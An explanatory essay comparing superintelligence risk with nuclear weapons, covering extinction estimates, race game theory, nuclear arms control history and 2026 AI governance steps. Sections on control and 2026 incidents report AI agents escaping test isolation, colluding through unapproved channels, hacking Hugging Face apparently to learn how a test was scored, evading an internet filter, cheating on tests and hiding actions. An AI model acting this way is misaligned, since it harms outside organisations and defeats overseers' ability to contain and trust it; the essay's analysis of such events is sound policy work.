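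The paper examines one proposed method of control, in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one. The researchers had AI models play four games in which one model tried to deceive or escape and another tried to stop it. From the results, they estimated that supervision of a much more capable system would succeed between 9.4% of the time, in a simulated escape from an AI company, and 51.7% of the time, in a debate where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. These results suggest that the method is weak, but they are poor evidence about extinction because the models were playing assigned roles and a system that escapes control does not necessarily kill anyone.

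Engels and colleagues also point out that the danger may recur. If each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of permanently escaping control, the chance of keeping control falls below one half after seven generations. If the chance is 1%, this takes 69 generations. Superintelligence would then be more like a state risk than a transition risk, because the danger would build up for as long as companies kept making systems they could not be sure of controlling.

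The Trinity calculation worked because physicists had a theory of how hot gas loses energy, and even pessimistic assumptions gave a safe answer. No comparable theory predicts what an AI system will try to do from how a company trains it. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result is very hard to interpret. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, writes in Persuasion that Amodei has estimated that we understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside these models.

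Assuming the worst about an AI system's aims and abilities doesn't help distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one, because under those assumptions every system escapes. Unlike nitrogen, an AI system may also behave differently if it detects a test.

AI companies could still calculate parts of the risk. Engels and colleagues mention an American standard for nuclear reactors, which allows less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year. Engineers estimate such rates from records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail. AI companies could keep similar records of how often agents get past each barrier around them. They could use these records to estimate the chance that an agent escapes from a test, but the chance that an escape leads to human extinction would remain a matter of judgement.

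### Would rivals race even if both preferred restraint?

In 1953 Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth notes that people often paired this image with the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. In the AI version of the game, each country would prefer a joint slowdown to a race but would race anyway.

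The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear brinkmanship to two enemies standing in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither would deliberately strike one, because the fire would kill both, but each can raise the risk of an accident to frighten the other into giving way. Game theorists represent this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the worst result is that neither swerves. In another game, the stag hunt or trust dilemma, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

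The table ranks the outcomes of each game for one country, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The paper argues that leaders see defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and loss of control over AI as a distant one. But the security formula leaves out the danger of losing control, so the model comes close to assuming its conclusion.

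*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because the race is so extremely dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop.

A simple calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that winning alone is worth *W* times as much to a country as joint restraint, that racing alone kills everyone with probability *d*, and that extinction is worth zero. If its rival holds back, the country gains by racing only if

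(1 − *d*) × *W* > 1

If winning is worth twice as much as restraint, holding back is the better choice only when the risk of extinction exceeds 50%. If winning is worth only 10% more, the threshold falls to about 9%. Which game the rivals are playing therefore depends on the size of the risk, which experts disagree about, and on how badly leaders want to win. A president who thinks AI will never kill anyone is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if his rival is not.

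Schelling's account of brinkmanship fits AI well in one respect, since a disaster that no one would choose could still happen by accident. But the rivals he described knew that they were in danger. AI developers disagree about whether there is any danger, and they may not recognise the dangerous moment when it comes. The Modern War Institute notes that aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters. It expects no equivalent for superintelligence, and thinks people may take some time to realise that they have built it.

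### Were the incidents of 2026 near misses?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

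Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, cites reports of AI agents that cheated in tests, hid their actions and worked together. In NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he argues that governments should require companies to report such incidents and let in independent auditors.

None of these incidents came close to causing extinction. The agents in July had nothing comparable to the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59, and no one has described how their attack could have led to mass deaths. OpenAI had also set them a hacking task. Breaking the limits of that task is a serious failure, but it is very different from forming a plan against humanity.

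The incidents are better evidence about safeguards. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. The isolation had failed, and the company did not know for nine days. These failures matter even though the damage was limited, because a far more dangerous system might face the same barriers. The involvement of 700 agents matters less, because agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes and so are not independent warnings.

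As with nuclear false alarms, we cannot calculate the rate of AI incidents from a list of known ones. Companies choose much of what they disclose, so some failures may stay hidden. They also run far more AI agents than they did a few years ago, so the number of incidents could rise even if each agent became safer.

The response is also some evidence about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In a strict prisoner's dilemma it would have kept training, although a short pause gives up much less than a permanent one.

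### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear weapon has no aims of its own. According to the Modern War Institute, nuclear security is a matter of controlling people through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety also means controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers. Miotti similarly describes nuclear weapons as tools and superintelligent systems as agents that could pursue their own objectives. Kluth thinks Cold War game theory fails here because the scorpions and drivers in its metaphors all stood for humans, and AI models could become players themselves.

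The contrast between nuclear weapons that people control and AI that could act on its own is less sharp than it looks. Russia has reportedly kept a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, which can pass on the authority to launch if an attack cuts off the country's leaders. Today's AI runs in data centres that people supply, repair and can switch off. The two dangers could also combine. In Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), a computer scientist suggests that an AI could persuade people to start a nuclear war by hacking early warning systems.

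Nuclear weapons have shown their destructive power by destroying two cities, whereas AI, as Klyman and Piliero point out, has not yet caused mass deaths. The evidence that either technology could cause human extinction is weak. Remote communities would probably survive a nuclear war, but a hostile superintelligence might look for survivors or keep changing the environment until no one could live in it. That scenario requires a system with such goals and enough control over factories, energy and machines to pursue them for years without human help, while nuclear war requires only weapons that already exist.

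AI is also a general-purpose technology. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can check whether enrichment stays below that level. AI has no comparable threshold, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023, and governments built two. AI's possible benefits are also much wider than those of nuclear technology, which Kluth says were mainly electricity. Giving up superintelligence could therefore mean giving up cures for diseases, and a fair comparison has to count that loss.

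General-purpose technologies tend to spread slowly. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who points out that electricity and the internet took years or decades to change economies, whereas everyone could see the atomic bomb's effect immediately. A slow spread would give people time to correct mistakes, but it would help much less against a single AI system that was already dangerous inside the company that built it.

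### Is AI more like nuclear winter?

Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack think public debate compares AI with the wrong nuclear danger. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), they argue that AI has less in common with a sudden nuclear attack than with a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. They point to disinformation, political polarisation and fake media, which already do harm without any superintelligence. They also fear that comparing AI with an all-out attack will revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

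*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops a similar idea. In a "decisive" catastrophe, one event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes an irreversible disaster. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock that a healthy society would survive, perhaps a war or a pandemic, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

This is a useful correction, because the worst harm from nuclear weapons may also be indirect. But the comparison with nuclear winter is loose. A nuclear winter starts with a sudden event, and researchers can trace each step from it to famine, even if they disagree about the quantities. No one has set out a comparable chain from disinformation to the permanent collapse of civilisation. Societies have also recovered from long periods of propaganda and division.

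Gradual harm from AI would leave more time to act than a sudden takeover. But it might not include a single event like the Castle Bravo nuclear test, which made the danger obvious.

### How likely do people think extinction from AI is?

Most recent estimates come from individuals, and they cover different events. Turner said in October 2026 that the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation was about one in three, based on intuition rather than a model. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reported this as a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years, which is a much stronger claim. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in September, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

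Surveys give lower figures. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Another group of respondents was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording probably influenced the answers. The table adds the 2022 forecasting tournament, the only source here whose question was about extinction alone by a fixed date late in the century.

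| Who | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2025 | 90% | Highly advanced AI poses an existential threat |
| Turner, 2026 | about 33% | Extinction or a derailment of civilisation |
| Hinton, quoted in 2026 | 10% to 20% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Coxon, 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or a permanent loss of power |
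| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% (median) | Extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Extinction by 2100 |
| Yann LeCun, cited in 2025 | negligible | AI escapes human control |

High estimates of the risk from AI get more attention than they deserve as a sample of researchers' opinions. A researcher who resigns and predicts disaster is more likely to make headlines than one who stays and expects none. The people who choose to work on AI safety were also probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with.

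Sceptics have several good arguments. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks that today's language models are not a route to human-level intelligence. A Brookings analysis argues that companies are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, and that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. It still says that developers will have to deal with the danger before they build superintelligence. Many sceptics also object that a story about a hypothetical machine cannot support a probability like 10%, however well informed the person who gives it.

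The claim that dangerous systems are far off has become harder to defend, because AI has progressed faster than the tournament's forecasters expected. The objection to the numbers is as strong as ever, because better performance in mathematics or hacking shows that AI is becoming more capable, but not that it will turn against people or that it could kill all of them if it did.

A person can accept the 2023 statement without accepting the highest estimates of the risk from AI. Even the superforecasters, who thought extinction from either AI or nuclear war very unlikely, rated AI as the greater danger, so they have reason to rank it with nuclear war. Someone who agrees with LeCun, or with Fodor's far lower estimate, doesn't have that reason to rank them together.

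## What does the history of nuclear control teach about governing AI?

People who want rules for AI have borrowed from almost every stage of nuclear history, from the first attempts at secrecy to the arms treaties of the late Cold War. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies that try to draw lessons for AI from this history. The studies cover rivalry between countries, international institutions, domestic safety regulation, and how governments first dealt with a powerful new technology.

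Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies warnings about what has already failed, examples of bold plans that would sound naive if serious people had not once proposed them, and concepts such as deterrence. Her sample probably favours this conclusion, because she left out works that make no recommendations for AI, which would tend to exclude writers who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach.

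A lesson can be good history and still be wrong for AI. Whether it applies depends on whether the conditions behind it still hold.

### Secrecy and spies

After Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he patented it and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938, he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and, in the spring of 1939, published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. American physicists began to hold back their papers only in 1940.

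One of the unpublished results, Enrico Fermi's finding that pure graphite could help to sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, may have mattered a great deal. German physicists never saw it. In 1941 they tested less pure graphite, wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme.

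Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign in 2015 and judged it a limited or ambiguous success at best, as Hatz reports. Grace thinks it probably contributed to the later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their research could lead.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, was much more secretive, but its secrecy failed too. Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. In a 2022 study, Toby Ord used this history to argue against leaving most AI safety work until developers are close to building a very powerful system. He argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for the safety work.

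How far this applies depends on what a thief steals. Fuchs supplied a design, but Soviet engineers still had to build a reactor and produce plutonium, and didn't test a bomb until August 1949. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, has the finished system and needs only enough computers to run it. Ord's warning therefore applies more strongly to stolen weights than it did to the bomb. A stolen training method is more like Fuchs's design, because the thief still needs many chips and months of work.

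Szilard also helped start the race he feared. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Germany never came close to a bomb, but the American project continued after its leaders learned this. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. This history is a reason to check what a rival is doing before starting such a programme, although nobody in 1939 could have ruled out a German bomb.

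### The Baruch Plan

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), whose study Hatz summarises, describe the years just after the war as a rare time when influential people considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb. Niels Bohr had raised the idea with Churchill and Roosevelt before the first test. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal worked out a detailed plan, under which an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Running a secret plant would itself break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what a country wanted it for.

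The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no great power could veto. Under his plan, the United States would hand over its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban the bomb and destroy its stocks before discussing inspection.

Either sequence of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required Soviet scientists to stop work while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet support.

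Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also included in Hatz's review, stress that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

That lesson seems to apply well to AI. Kluth writes that Trump believes the United States is slightly ahead of China, and that China's leaders see no way to slow down without losing. A freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead, but the US government would probably reject a plan that let China catch up first.

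Still, nobody knows whether a fairer offer would have worked in 1946. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb ten months before Baruch's speech, and he may have wanted one whatever the offer. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying on a single case.

The plan also came after the destruction of two cities, and they think the shock explains why governments briefly took such radical ideas seriously. If AI governance needs a similar shock, having detailed plans ready beforehand would help, since the opportunity for nuclear control had mostly gone by the end of 1946.

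### The treaty and the agency

A less ambitious bargain lasted much longer. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries share peaceful nuclear technology in return for promises not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and check that countries kept those promises. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament, and the others promise not to build nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections.

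Several leading figures want a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has pointed to the agency as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an equivalent, and OpenAI's Sam Altman often mentions the agency.

Other proposals are closer to the treaty. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes that member countries regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and keep essential inputs, such as chips, from non-members. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested that only countries with strong enough AI rules should have powerful chips. Hatz notes a common criticism of such clubs, that they divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it. Critics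 make the same objection to the nuclear treaty.

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, and many people credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian, gives reasons to doubt that the treaty deserves most of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, and Argentina and Brazil lost interest after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to get the bomb and succeeded.

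These cases suggest that the treaty was probably not the main reason countries held back, but inspections still helped. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to check each other's nuclear plants, so each could see that the other had stopped. Pressure also works better when someone can verify the result. The lesson for AI may be that countries have to want an agreement before inspectors can make it last.

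The nuclear treaty also offered countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons, and a similar bargain could work better for AI. Sharing nuclear technology can help a country build a bomb. In 1974 India tested one with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. A company can let foreigners use an AI model over the internet without giving them the weights, so it can share many of the benefits and keep control of the system. But whoever runs the servers can also cut users off, and countries that depend on this access might not consider the exchange fair.

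The political conditions are harder to reproduce. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States and China do not yet agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like. Another difficulty is that nuclear controls took a long time to establish. The agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the treaty took effect nearly 25 years after the bombing.

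### Verifying an agreement

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests.

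Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Suppose 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random. They would have a 6% chance of catching a single secret test with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. If a country held five secret tests that year, the chance of catching at least one would be 28% with three visits and 55% with seven. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious tremors, but governments would still have to decide what chance of detection was acceptable.

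Inspectors have an easier task with bomb material because nobody can copy plutonium. They compare what a plant should contain with what they find there:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Measurement errors limit even the accounting of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

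The same calculation could apply to AI chips, which inspectors could at least count exactly. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues (2024) favour controls on computing hardware because it is physical and its supply chain is concentrated. Mauricio Baker (2023) thinks verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focus on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the methods in advance.

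The calculation fails for model weights because a thief can copy a file without reducing the owner's stock. Sastry and colleagues accept that releasing weights has no nuclear equivalent and could undermine controls on hardware.

| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to get more | Run a reactor and separate the plutonium from its fuel | Buy them from a small number of suppliers | Copy a file |
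| Signs of a hidden stock | Radiation and the plants that made it | Electricity use and heat, when many run together | Almost none |
| Owner's stock after a theft | Smaller | Smaller | Unchanged |

Inspectors also have to find the places they need to check. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared. A large data centre is easy to see from above, but its owner could claim to be running an ordinary internet service. To check that claim, inspectors would need to know what the chips had been doing.

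Limits on computing also weaken over time. Suppose the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability halves every year. After five years, a developer could train that system with 1/32 of the computing, and a limit based on today's needs would no longer apply to it. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not fallen nearly as much since 1945.

Daley examines a possible agreement that would require the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's progress, but both could continue to build more powerful systems.

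He argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Detailed records would reassure the other country but might reveal commercial or military secrets, while vague ones would leave doubts that opponents of the agreement could use to demand more inspections. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot cheating, but also help them work out secrets from the same records. Chips that use cryptography to prove how they were used, without revealing the training process, might ease this conflict, but they would have to work well enough for two governments that each suspect the other of tampering with them.

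### Deterrence by sabotage

If nobody can verify an agreement, countries might still restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a variation on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Hatz explains, a country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would risk an attack on its AI infrastructure, and fear of this could deter it.

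Cold War deterrence depended on each superpower having enough missiles, on submarines and elsewhere, that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. AI deterrence depends instead on each country's data centres remaining easy to sabotage, which gives each country an incentive to hide or protect them. The superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly because defences could weaken the threat of retaliation. An equivalent treaty for AI would require governments to leave their most valuable data centres exposed to sabotage.

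A closer precedent is Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Iraq continued its programme in secret. The United States considered attacking China's bomb programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it. The United States and China now both have large nuclear arsenals, so an attack on a data centre in either country could start the kind of war the threat is supposed to prevent.

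The attacker would also have to act at the right time. A reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide, but a company could make an AI breakthrough with better software on computers it already had. Attacking too early would risk a war over a harmless project, and attacking too late might achieve nothing. These problems make it doubtful that sabotage could provide stability, even if some government might try it.

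Baum and colleagues (2022) propose the opposite threat, retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure. They hope this would let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. But the better that threat worked, the less anyone would fear sabotage, so it is hard to see how a country could rely on both threats.

Kluth observes that players in a prisoner's dilemma can reach stability if they play many rounds, and thinks the Cold War superpowers did. Suppose a country scores 3 points when both hold back, 4 when it races alone and 2 when both race. Suppose also that once one of them races, both race in every later round. If *δ* is the chance of another round, holding back is at least as good as racing when

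3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

This simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. Countries that expect the rivalry to continue therefore have a reason to cooperate. That reason would disappear if a country could win permanently in one round, because its rival would have no chance to punish it later. Daley makes the same point about agreements, arguing that a leader who expects a temporary advantage may value warning of the other side's progress, but one who expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept monitoring.

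### Is the nuclear model misleading?

In the AI Frontiers article, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model for AI policy as "conceptually flawed". Their main reason, which Klyman and Piliero also give, is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A rule for powerful chips could therefore affect hospitals, banks and research laboratories.

Other critics focus on who makes the decisions. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and Gibbons compares this with the power of AI company heads to release systems that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer mainly to investors.

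Gibbons also notes that the American military, which has to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, tries to let as few people as possible near them, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their systems. The companies do hold back some systems, but the government has not always welcomed such caution. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Department of Defense named the company a supply chain risk, a designation that courts have found unlawful.

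The *Foreign Affairs* essay, as Gibbons quotes it, says nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capable AI system. It also argues that AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The incidents in which AI systems escaped their tests alarmed Washington, but they did little damage, and most people never noticed them.

The essay also questions how successful nuclear control has been. It argues that the world has depended partly on luck, according to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Norocul se poate epuiza* (2026). During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. If the world avoided nuclear war mostly by luck, copying the methods of nuclear control would be a poor plan for AI.

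Hatz replies that such differences do not make the comparison useless, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. The review contains several examples, such as the Baruch Plan and the problems of an IAEA for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to use it as the main guide. If success and failure both count as useful lessons, no evidence could show that the comparison is bad. The usefulness of nuclear history has to be judged against that of other histories, such as aviation, medicine and finance, and many of the studies in the review combine several of them.

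The critics are most persuasive when they argue against copying whole nuclear institutions. Their objections matter less for particular tools, such as a method of checking records, which can work for chips whether or not AI resembles a bomb.

### Lessons from nuclear power stations

Some of the most practical proposals for governing AI draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations, which most arguments about the bomb leave out. Hatz finds the studies of domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic. One proposal would require AI developers, like nuclear plant operators, to prove that certain risks are below a fixed limit before they continue, so that regulators would not have to prove danger first. Another would specify in advance which incidents companies must report. Researchers have also looked at nuclear liability laws, which often make the operator responsible for an accident, require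 insurance and cap total liability.

These methods assume that somebody can measure the risk, which is still much harder for AI than for a reactor. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. In that case, a safety rule would need to limit releases as well as require precautions.

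In the October podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Nuclear history partly supports this view. Congress put American atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, long before any nuclear treaty. But the same law stopped the United States from sharing bomb research with Britain, which then built its own bomb, so domestic law can also encourage a technology to spread.

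### The steps of 2026

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee on each company's board. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The best nuclear precedent for such a promise is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects and grades nuclear plants, and poor grades can raise their insurance costs. A government regulator can also shut an unsafe plant. Self-policing worked in the nuclear industry partly because companies faced consequences if they ignored it, but the accord has no regulator with that kind of power behind it.

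Talks between the United States and China about AI have a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios.

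Such a channel is worth having, and it does not require either country to slow down. Its main weakness is that a country can report only what it knows about. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. In a crisis, a government could wrongly blame a foreign army during such a delay.

Nuclear testing offers a mixed precedent for Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and exploded the Tsar Bomba within two months. But although the treaty banning all tests has never come into force, the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. By then it had conducted more than a thousand tests and had less to learn from another, whereas AI companies still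 expect to gain a great deal from the next training run.

Amodei's plan also calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept them. This could help with verification, but only if the evaluators can publish what they find and stay when a company wants them to leave.

A treaty would demand much more. In one proposal from Hatz's review, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) adapt the Non-Proliferation Treaty to allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with rules for its use and a system for sharing the benefits. The history of the test ban suggests a narrower agreement might come first. In 1963 governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance and left the others for later. An AI agreement could likewise start with very large data centres, which inspectors can find, though it would miss smaller ones. The United States and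 the Soviet Union moved their tests underground after 1963 and continued for decades, so an AI agreement would also need a plan for how developers might respond to the limit.
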